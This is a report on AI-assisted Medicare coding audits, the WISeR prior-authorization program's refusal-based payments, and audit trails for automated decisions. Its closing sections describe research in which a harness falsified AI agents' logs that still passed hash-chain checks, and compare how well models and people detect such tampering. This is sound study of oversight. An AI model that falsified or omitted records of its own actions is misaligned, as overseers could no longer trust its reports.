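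CMS has therefore also restricted which diagnoses count toward risk scores. From 2027, it will ignore diagnoses that come from a chart review and aren't linked to a visit or other encounter, except for patients who switch insurers. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) reports that this should lower average payments to insurers by 1.5%. The change reduces the reward for searching charts only for diagnoses to add, however accurate the software is.

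CMS requires diagnoses to be linked to a visit, so insurers and clinics could get doctors to record them during one. The Justice Department alleged that coders at Complete Health, a medical group, put diagnosis codes into patients' records as "suggestions" before their appointments and that the company pressured doctors to add them. Complete Health settled for $14.1 million. Software could make such suggestions for every patient. A doctor who accepts one provides the required link to a visit, so insurers and clinics could earn more when automation bias leads doctors to accept them.

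### How CMS audits the codes

CMS checks diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. It selects a sample of an insurer's patients and asks for the medical records behind their diagnoses. Coders decide whether the records support each diagnosis. The insurer can send up to two records per condition, and one valid record is enough.

These audits have recovered little money. In *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, a CMS memo to insurers, Ferraina (2026) acknowledges that the last significant recovery was for 2007. Audits for 2011 to 2013 found that 5% to 8% of payments were excessive, but CMS had not collected the money by January 2026.

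In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible plan each year, hire more coders and use better technology. It aimed to clear the backlog for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026, according to the consultancy BRG (2025). CMS missed that deadline. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 CMS had begun audits for six of those seven years and expected to publish its first findings by the end of the year.

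Ferraina's memo describes the AI that CMS plans to buy as a support tool for coders. Certified human coders will make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment determination, and CMS will fully test the tool first. The human review protects insurers from repaying money because of a machine's mistake. But the memo's literal wording would let software decide alone that a record does support a code. If the software wrongly accepted a code, taxpayers would bear the cost and coders wouldn't see the mistake.

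A month later, CMS asked the public basic questions about such tools in its request for information on CRUSH: which products best help coders with large volumes of records, what features prevent hallucinations (plausible but invented output), and how to display AI recommendations to reviewers. It also asked whether AI could address underpayments as well as overpayments. The display matters because a coder who sees only the passage that supports a code may miss a later page that rules it out.

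The inspector general runs separate audits that focus on suspicious codes. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that two of these audits found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. In another audit, of the Michigan insurer Priority Health, records did not support the diagnosis in 252 of 300 sampled cases (84%). The auditors sampled only codes they already considered high-risk, so this error rate doesn't apply to all the insurer's codes. Priority Health disputed some of the findings.

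### The dispute over extrapolation

CMS recovers little money from checking a sample unless it can extrapolate, which means applying the sample's results to all the insurer's patients. If CMS finds an average overpayment of $300 among 200 sampled patients, and the insurer has 40,000 patients, it can recover $60,000 without extrapolating or $12 million with extrapolation.

The sample's uncertainty, measured in dollars, grows with the size of the bill. CMS intends to sample between 35 and 200 patients from each plan. If 20% of them have an unsupported diagnosis, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points with 200 patients and 13 points with 35.

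Insurers also object that CMS wouldn't apply a fee-for-service adjuster, an allowance for unsupported codes in traditional Medicare. The consultancy Avalere (2022) explains that the adjuster would set a permissible level of error, and CMS would recover only payments above that level.

The case for an adjuster depends on how CMS calculates the value of each code. Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a kidney disease code, but only 80 have the disease. Those 80 cost an extra $5,000 each and the other 20 cost nothing extra, so the average is $4,000, which is what CMS pays insurers per code. An insurer with the same mix of patients receives $400,000, which covers the cost of their kidney disease. If CMS then takes back $4,000 for each of the 20 unsupported codes, the insurer is $80,000 short.

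The arithmetic is right but assumes that the 20 patients are really healthier. If they have kidney disease that their doctors documented poorly, they cost as much as the others, and the model's price per code is not too low. Even with an adjuster, an insurer would still be accountable if its share of unsupported codes were higher than traditional Medicare's, which could easily happen after a one-way search.

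CMS had planned since 2012 to use an adjuster, but its 2023 rule adopted extrapolation without one. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the relevant parts of the rule on procedural grounds. CMS's reasons for the 2023 rule differed from those in its 2018 proposal, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* reports that the court also held that the error was not harmless, because insurers had relied on the earlier position.

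The government appealed. At a hearing in October 2026, the appeal judges seemed to doubt that CMS had followed the proper steps (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*). Without waiting for the outcome, CMS issued its CRUSH proposal in November 2026, which would again allow extrapolation without an adjuster for payments from 2018 onwards, and with smaller samples. CMS estimates that the changes could recover about $9 billion for each year audited (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*). Proposing the rule again may fix the procedural fault, but insurers can still challenge the lack of an adjuster.

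### Language models as medical coders

Language models are much better at assigning medical codes when they can look them up. In *Assessing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025), Klang and colleagues tested nine models on notes from 500 emergency visits in New York. Each model first described the diagnosis in words, then received similar descriptions from a database of past visits and chose the best match. The lookup step improved the models' coding, and reviewers who didn't know where the codes came from often preferred the ones chosen with lookup to the doctors' codes.

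*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024), an older and better-known study, reported much worse results. Models were given the official description of a code and asked for the code. GPT-4, the best of them, gave exactly the right answer for 34% of codes in the current US diagnosis system. But the models had to recall thousands of arbitrary strings from memory, which no insurer needs them to do, so the result is weak evidence of how current models perform with access to a code list.

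Neither study tests what a RADV coder does. An emergency note is short and usually has one main diagnosis, whereas a chart can run to hundreds of pages. The coder has to decide whether anything in the chart supports a code the insurer has already submitted. The rate of exact matches is also a poor measure of payment errors. Confusing two diabetes codes may not change the payment, because both may fall into the same payment category, but confusing an old stroke with a new one can change it. CMS should therefore test how often its tool gets the payment category wrong, and count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected diagnoses separately.

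### When the target is wrong

Predicting cost makes sense for paying insurers but less sense for finding patients who need help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They used records from a large hospital to study a care-management algorithm that gave Black patients the same scores as less sick White patients.

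The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for a program that offered extra care. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the program. At the top 3% cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so lower predicted spending did not mean better health. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

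Someone reviewing one case at a time would have had little chance of noticing this. A nurse who saw only the selected patients would have found them sick enough to belong in the program. A doctor who saw a patient below the threshold might have thought his score too low but would have had no reason to connect it with race. Patients with the same score vary a great deal in how many illnesses they have. If that number typically varies by about 2.5 either way (an assumed figure), the doctor would need to compare about 50 Black and 50 White patients with similar scores to distinguish a difference of one illness from chance.

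The hospital's doctors reviewed some patients individually, but their choices corrected only a small part of the disparity. The researchers found the disparity by comparing groups, which they could do because they had everyone's scores, illnesses and race. When they worked with the manufacturer to retrain the algorithm on a combination of health and cost, the disparity in illness between Black and White patients with the same score fell by 84%.

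## Medicare's WISeR program as a test of required clinician review

Medicare's WISeR program requires a clinician to review refusals, but it pays the company that runs the reviews and supplies the clinician only when that company refuses. The program therefore tests how well required clinician review protects patients under that incentive.

CMS launched WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in traditional Medicare on January 1, 2026, and it is due to run until the end of 2031. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that traditional Medicare had rarely used prior authorization before. The program covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. It does not cover emergency care. The 13 kinds of service cost traditional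 Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, and skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

A different company reviews requests in each of the six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

### How a request moves through the program

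Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), she can send a request to Innovaccer directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. Innovaccer uses software and clinical staff to compare the request with Medicare's coverage rules. It should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's health.

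If the request meets the rules, the company issues an affirmation, which is valid for 120 days. No clinician has to see the request first. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the agency's aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

Before the company can issue a non-affirmation on medical grounds, a clinician has to review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. The doctor can then correct the request and resubmit it as many times as she likes. When she resubmits, she can also ask for a peer-to-peer call with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition.

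She can't appeal the non-affirmation itself. To get a right of appeal, she has to give the injection, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Before the injection, she must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not cover it.

She can also skip prior authorization, give the injection and send the bill. The contractor then holds the claim while Innovaccer asks for the patient's records, and she has 45 days to send them.

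| Step | Must a clinician act? |
|---|---|
| Affirming a request | No |
| Refusing a request on medical grounds | Yes |
| Refusing a request because of technical errors | Unclear |
| Dismissing a request, for example because the Medicare number is invalid | No |
| Peer-to-peer call | Yes, one with expertise in the condition |
| Denying a claim for a service that the company already refused to affirm | No new review |
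| Paying or denying a claim sent without prior authorization, once the records arrive | Yes |
| Denying such a claim because no records arrived within 45 days | No |

The third row is unclear because the guide mentions refusals for technical errors separately from medical review, while CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says every non-affirmation will receive a medical review. The seventh row is unusual because, according to CMS, a clinician reviews every claim of this kind, including those the company approves, whereas most US rules require clinician review only for denials.

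From July 2026, companies can exempt a doctor from the process if she has made at least ten requests and had 90% of them affirmed. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company can check up to ten of her claims after Medicare has paid them.

### What the companies earn

For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays the company

B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

where B is the regional benchmark, d is the discount and q is the quality multiplier. The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid for a visit that included the service, without the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts it because Medicare would have saved that money without WISeR. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores for accuracy, timeliness and other measures.

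If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the company earns $225 for a refusal and nothing for an affirmation. The lowest quality multiplier reduces the payment for a refusal to $202.50.

Press accounts differ on the companies' share of the savings. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* puts it at up to 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25%. CMS changed the payment terms in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

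The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. A company can miss 15% of the available quality points without losing any money. At the lowest level, a company that would otherwise earn $225,000 from 1,000 refusals would earn $202,500, and it could make up the loss with about 111 more refusals. Even if refusing more doubtful requests lowers its accuracy score, it can still earn more overall, unless CMS uses its power to withhold payments or remove the company from the program.

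### When nobody contests a refusal

A company loses its payment for a refusal if it affirms a resubmission made within 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds. It keeps the full $225 if it refuses an injection the patient was entitled to and nobody contests the refusal.

The company keeps this payment if the patient decides to go without treatment, because a doctor who never gives the injection has no claim to submit and therefore nothing to appeal. If the doctor waits five months and then gets the same injection affirmed, the 120-day limit has passed, and the guide's definitions count this as a new request. The company therefore apparently keeps its payment for the first refusal, even though Medicare ends up paying for the injection.

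CMS argues that its payment terms discourage wrong refusals, because companies bear the cost of handling every resubmission and can't earn a second payment by refusing the same request again. How well this works depends on how many doctors resubmit. Suppose handling a resubmission costs the company $50, and doctors get a share s of wrong refusals reversed this way. The company's average gain from a wrong refusal is then

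(1 − s) × $225 − s × $50

which is positive unless doctors get more than about 82% of wrong refusals reversed. If the clinician's first review also costs $50 more than an automatic affirmation, the break-even point falls to about 64%. (Both costs are invented.)

This arithmetic doesn't show that any company refuses requests it knows are valid. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal records show that CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The incentive could affect decisions without anyone telling a clinician to refuse a request, because the company also chooses the software, its thresholds and how much time each clinician gets.

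### What the records show about the safeguards

Much of what is known about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) in March, asking a federal court in California to make CMS release the program's records. EFF published the first batch in September and another in October.

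The records show that companies often missed the three-day deadline. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company | What CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
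| Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Innovaccer | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working when an extension ran out on February 5 |
| Virtix | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions |

Besides causing delay, a missing or blank letter keeps a doctor from knowing why the company refused her request, so she can't correct it or prepare for a peer-to-peer call. These problems suggest that resubmission, one of the main protections against a wrong refusal, did not work properly in some states at first.

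In their written replies to CMS, Genzeon and Zyter mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. The released files contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes thousands of these refusals as inappropriate, but a count can't show whether they were. The refusal rate could be high because CMS chose services it thought doctors overused, and because many early requests may have lacked documents that doctors didn't know they needed. It could equally be high because the software is bad or because a company refuses whenever it is in doubt.

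About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would affirm every request automatically until the software was ready. The plan complied with the clinician rule, which doesn't apply to affirmations. It would have protected patients from wrongful refusals, but it would also have defeated the program's purpose by letting unnecessary operations through, and it would have earned Innovaccer nothing.

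Automatic affirmation did not guarantee prompt treatment either. In March, doctors in Ohio complained of long waits, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that must accompany a claim. EFF's account doesn't establish how long Innovaccer affirmed every request, so some of these delays may have come after it stopped.

CMS did use its power to demand corrective action plans from Innovaccer and Virtix. It warned Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed the deadline. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) points out that the Virtix plan concerned turnaround times, not accuracy. Deadlines are easier to enforce than accuracy because CMS can check whether they were met without rereading a patient's record.

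### Missing evidence about the clinicians

The records contain little evidence on whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. EFF's published inventory of the files it received includes the companies' contracts, figures on turnaround times and a guide to how CMS audits the companies. It lists no accuracy audit results, figures on how long clinicians spent on their reviews, or override rates. EFF had asked for audits and accuracy tests, and CMS was still releasing records in the autumn, so some of this evidence may be released later.

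Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress asked in a letter when CMS would release its audits and how many refusals the companies had reversed after peer-to-peer calls.

The two companies could feasibly have given every refusal a genuine review. At ten minutes each, 20,000 refusals take about 3,300 hours, or three months of full-time work for six to seven clinicians. A single clinician covering both companies would have had about a minute and a half per refusal. Records of review times and staffing would therefore show fairly quickly whether the companies had enough clinicians.

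Without such records, the best evidence about the quality of review is anecdotal. In *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a KFF Health News report published by CBS News, Oklahoma radiologist James Webb describes a patient who needed a spinal procedure. Webb had documented four times that the patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back.

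Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details. Software could make the error in Webb's case by finding the word "numbness" and missing the "no" before it, but so could a person reading too fast. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any hallucinations. Whether software or a person made the mistakes, a clinician should have caught them by comparing the reason for refusal with the patient's record. A handful of complaints can't show how often such mistakes happen, because doctors have little reason to contact reporters about correct decisions.

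TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's argument that a human in the loop is "probably not enough" because the clinician also needs enough time and the authority to override the AI. Even then, automation bias could lead the clinician to accept a wrong recommendation. EFF's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

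### Did patients lose care they needed?

Patients in the six states received fewer of the covered services after WISeR began. In a research letter published in JAMA in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared how use of these services changed between 2024–2025 and the first six months of 2026 in the WISeR states and in the rest of the country. This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in other states from the change in WISeR states. If use fell by 18% in the WISeR states and 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the program would be a fall of roughly 15%.

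HealthDay (2026) gives these results, which come from a database of more than 310 million patient records:

| Service | Change in monthly visits in WISeR states | Relative to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

TechTarget reports that use of services outside the program did not change significantly. This makes other explanations for the fall, such as a general shortage of appointments, less likely. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded the study. One of the two researchers has ties to Arnold Ventures, and the other has ties to a health insurer.

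As Neprash acknowledges, the study can't show whether patients needed the care they didn't get. It counts billed visits, so the data don't distinguish a missing injection that would have relieved severe pain from one that would have done nothing. The fall also isn't a count of refusals, because some doctors may have stopped proposing injections, either because they couldn't justify them or to avoid the paperwork for justified ones.

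Part of the fall may also be due to delay. Hanson reports that hospitals in Washington said in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. An injection requested in May and given in July would count as a lost visit in the first half of the year. Other patients may have gone to another state for treatment. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets injections for back pain, told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for them. If many patients did this, the study would overstate the fall, because their visits would move from a WISeR state to a comparison state.

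CMS could learn much more by having independent physicians reread a random sample of refusals, as the HHS inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. To learn what happens to patients whose doctors never made a request, researchers would have to follow similar patients in states with and without WISeR and compare their pain, mobility and later treatment.

### The case for WISeR

CMS's best argument is that traditional Medicare already gives doctors a financial reason to make bad decisions, because it pays them for each service. A clinic earns more by giving injections and operations that patients don't need, and these can cause pain, bleeding and infection. The HHS inspector general found that spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, which is hard to explain by patients' needs alone.

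CMS also stresses that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, so a correct refusal withholds only a payment that existing rules didn't allow. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs the program, described its aim as reducing inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud and abuse, so most of the doctors who have to do the paperwork aren't the ones CMS is worried about. The exemption for doctors with good records should reduce this burden, if companies apply it fairly.

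The companies defend the speed of their software. Friese told KFF Health News that Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. This helps those patients, but the figure excludes requests that the data seem not to support. If those were 40% of requests, only about 53% of all requests would get an immediate yes. The figure also depends on the software correctly recognizing which requests the data support.

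These arguments justify checking the services more closely, but not paying only for refusals. CMS pays Medicare's regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. It could pay the WISeR companies a fee for each review and deduct money for wrong approvals and wrong refusals. CMS would then have to pay even if the reviews saved nothing, whereas under WISeR the companies take that risk. A flat fee would also reward fast reviews over careful ones. But it would remove the companies' financial reason to prefer refusals, which the current payment cuts for poor quality are probably too small to offset.

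### WISeR's legal and political status

No court has stopped WISeR, and EFF's lawsuit seeks records, not an end to the program. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress first. GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies, Hanson reports. That finding is hard to reconcile with CMS's description of the companies as applying existing coverage rules.

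In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR. Democratic senators tried to overturn the program in July, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up their resolution. The spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the program running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could use the next spending bill to end WISeR. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027.

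CMS still plans to expand WISeR. An internal planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services it could add. Some of these are much more urgent than a steroid injection for chronic back pain, so delays like those in the program's first months could do far more harm.

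## What an audit trail records

Nobody can find out months later how carefully a WISeR clinician reviewed a refusal unless someone recorded it at the time. A good record lets an outsider reconstruct the case, including what the software recommended and what the clinician looked at. Insurers can protect the record against later changes fairly cheaply, but showing that it was originally true and complete is harder.

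### Decision logs, audit trails and other records

A decision log records the inputs, the software's output, and the reviewer's action and reasons for a single determination. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of events from which an outsider can reconstruct how determinations were made. It includes decision logs and events that affect many cases at once, such as a change to a threshold.

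Other records overlap with these but can't replace them. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a scan:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who opened the patient's file, and when | What they decided |
| Data provenance | Where a lab result came from and who changed it | How anyone used it |
| Model documentation | How developers built and tested the software | What the software did in this case |
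| Explanation | A reason for the software's output | Who acted on the output, and whether the reason is the real one |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an audit trail should also record who approved each change to a system and why. In one of its hypothetical cases, patients get late follow-up after their clinicians start using AI to draft visit notes. Investigators need to know which version was running, how its settings had changed and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. In many organizations, that information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

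### One refusal, field by field

This fictional record describes a request for back surgery, which the insurer covers only after six weeks of physiotherapy.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case and inputs | Request 20417, second submission, 46 pages, received March 3 at 09:12 | What information did the insurer have? |
| Model and prompt | Model 4.2, prompt 31, random sampling off | Which software made the recommendation? |
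| Policy | Back surgery policy, version 7, in force from January 1 | Which rules applied that day? |
| Output and score | Refuse: "no physiotherapy in record"; 22% probability that the request meets the policy | What did the software recommend? |
| Threshold | Automatic approval above 85%, set by the medical policy committee on December 12 | Why did a person get this case, and who decided that? |
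| Reviewer | Dr. Lena Ortiz, orthopaedic surgeon, opened the file at 14:02 | Was the reviewer qualified? |
| First view | "Unsure", 14:05 | What did she think before she saw the output? |
| Shown | Recommendation, score and summary, 14:05 | What could have influenced her? |
| Opened | Pages 1 to 12 before she saw the output, the policy afterwards | What did she check? |
| Time | 6 minutes with the file active | Did she have time to check it? |
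| Final view and action | Refused, 14:08; letter sent, 16:40 | What was the determination, and when did it take effect? |
| Reasons | "No evidence of six weeks of physiotherapy" | Why did she refuse? |
| Later reversal | Reversed on appeal, March 21; physiotherapy notes found on page 38 | Was the refusal wrong, and what went wrong? |

The record points to two mistakes. The software missed page 38, and Ortiz accepted its finding without opening that page. She was unsure until she saw the recommendation, so it probably persuaded her. If the insurer had logged only her signature, it could not have told whether she misjudged the notes or never read them.

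The input field also shows whether the insurer had the evidence when it refused, which appeal statistics don't show. In this case it did, because page 38 was among the 46 pages it received on March 3. The policy version lets an auditor judge the refusal by the rules in force at the time, even if the insurer later drops the physiotherapy requirement.

Different people need different parts of the record. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: checking single outputs, looking for patterns across many cases (systemic oversight), and enforcing rules and contracts (compliance oversight). An appeal reviewer needs page 38, while a developer needs to find every refusal in which the software missed a faxed page. The developer can do this only if the insurer records the cause of each reversal in a searchable form.

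A detailed audit record can still leave out what the reviewer did before signing. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori et al., 2026) proposes a system that checks the steps an AI assistant suggests when it coordinates care, such as sending a patient's papers to a nursing facility. The system has not been used in live care. Its decision record covers the evidence, the version of each policy, the alternatives rejected and the required signatures. It has no field for which pages the signer opened or how long she took, so it could prove that she signed but would give little evidence of whether she had used her own judgement.

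A signature should also identify exactly what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent logs that a user clicked "confirm", but the firm's separate authorization server has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email violates the firm's policy. Likewise, Ortiz's signature should identify the second submission and the recommendation she saw. If the doctor sends a third submission, the old signature doesn't cover it.

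Zhao accepts batch approval if the approval lists every item. A doctor could therefore pass this test by signing a list of 50 denials at once. Zhao acknowledges that no such record shows what the approver understood.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An insurer that loses an appeal might be tempted to improve its records afterwards. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

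hash of this entry = H(hash of previous entry + contents of this entry)

where H is the hash function and + means joining the two pieces of data. Here are three entries from Ortiz's case, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, Ortiz opens the file | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | 14:08, Ortiz refuses the request | 7f3a | c21e |
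| 3 | 16:40, insurer sends the letter | c21e | 98b4 |

Suppose someone changes 14:08 to 14:28 so that the review appears to have taken 26 minutes. Entry 2 now has a different hash, say 5d90, but entry 3 still contains the old one, c21e. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

The person could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent this, the insurer has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control at regular intervals. If a regulator received 98b4 that evening, a rewritten chain would end in a different hash. Wu and colleagues require this kind of outside witness, along with storage that nobody can overwrite and a read-only copy for the institution's overseers. Without the witness, somebody with enough access could also delete the last entries and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. Even with a witness, the insurer can rewrite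 anything it has added since it last sent a hash.

### What an intact chain doesn't prove

A hash chain protects entries after the software writes them. If the software wrongly records that Ortiz opened page 38, the chain will preserve the false entry.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested programs that run AI coding agents and record what the agents do. They made one program falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs, the program left out something the AI had written, and in another 14 it added a sentence the AI never wrote. The record passed its hash-chain check in all 28 runs.

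Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, a popular program called SWE-agent, which the researchers ran unmodified, produced records that looked complete but left out actions the AI had requested. The program had rejected the AI's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked language models and people whether anyone had changed the records. They also kept a separate record outside the program and automatically compared it with the altered ones.

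| Method | Altered records noticed | Untouched records wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority vote of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with an outside record | 97% | 0% |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, with 66 altered records and 84 untouched ones. The researchers deliberately made the alterations hard to spot, and a coding agent's record differs from an insurer's log. But people reading insurance logs should have similar difficulty, because a plausible entry about a review that never took place looks like any other entry.

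The language models also overestimated how well the record supported their answers. The share of their evidence that they described as independently supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the true share. An insurer that uses AI to audit its own logs should therefore check which entries come from an outside source instead of asking the AI.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system for AI agents and lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all.

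A missing entry matters most when an insurer makes a claim about all its cases. Suppose it says that a clinician reviewed every refusal last year. Under Zhao's rules, an auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if a single refusal had no review and the review log is complete for that period.
- It is supported if an independent record shows every refusal and each one has a matching review.
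- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Suppose an insurer claims that every refusal was reviewed, but 1,000 patients received refusal letters and the log contains 990 reviews. If the log is complete, the claim is false. If the insurer lost part of the log when it moved to a new server, the claim cannot be proved or disproved. An insurer could therefore do better by losing its records than by keeping them. Zhao proposes that auditors report a lost log as a separate failure, which would remove some of that advantage.

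WISeR already has part of an independent record. According to CMS, Medicare's claims system generates a tracking number for each prior authorization request, and the company must send its determination to the regional contractor. The company can't hide a request that a doctor submits through the contractor, but if she submits it directly to the company, the contractor learns of it only if the company reports it. The doctor still has her own copy.

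For claims reviewed before payment, the company must also send the contractor its medical review log for record retention and audit. This makes it harder for the company to change the log later, but the company still wrote it. The contractor can count the reviews and compare them with the claims, but it can't confirm that a clinician read the patient's record.

### How long organizations must keep records

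The main US privacy law for health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its security rule covers insurers, most clinicians and the companies that handle patient data for them. Medicare Advantage plans have further duties under their contracts with CMS.

| Rule | What it requires | Period |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information | None stated |
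| HIPAA documentation, 45 CFR 164.316(b) | Written security policies, and records of any action the rule says to document | 6 years from creation or from when the document was last in effect, whichever is later |
| Medicare Advantage contracts, 42 CFR 422.504(d) | Books, records and other evidence that let CMS audit the plan and evaluate its services | 10 years |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime | No storage period |
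| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Developers keep the logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use the system keep the logs under their control | At least 6 months |

HIPAA requires activity logs, but it's unclear whether the six-year retention period applies to them, so keeping them for six years is the cautious choice. HIPAA also mainly covers who accessed health information, so a hospital could satisfy it with an access log that contains no thresholds, recommendations or reasons. The Medicare Advantage rule comes closer to covering decision logs, because CMS can hardly evaluate a plan's refusals without knowing how the plan made them, but it doesn't list the fields in a decision log either.

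The European duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, start in December 2027 for Annex III uses. Six months may be too short for a disputed case. In Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna, the independent review came seven months after his blood test. Other European or national laws can set a different period. Zhao also points out that Article 12 requires logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim. An auditor could have a log of every login and error message and still be unable to tell why a patient's request failed.

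### Formats and draft standards

Hospitals and insurers can exchange records in a common format called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). Its AuditEvent record type covers who did what and when, and its Provenance record type covers where a piece of data came from. Neither has a dedicated field for an approval threshold or a reviewer's first view, so an insurer would have to add its own.

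When an audit trail refers to health data, the insurer has to save the data or point to a fixed version, because patients' records change. The sample record in *ClinGuard* refers to a patient's kidney test through a search for her most recent result, so an auditor who repeats the search a month later may get a newer result. The record also contains a hash of the original data, which would reveal the difference but couldn't restore the old result.

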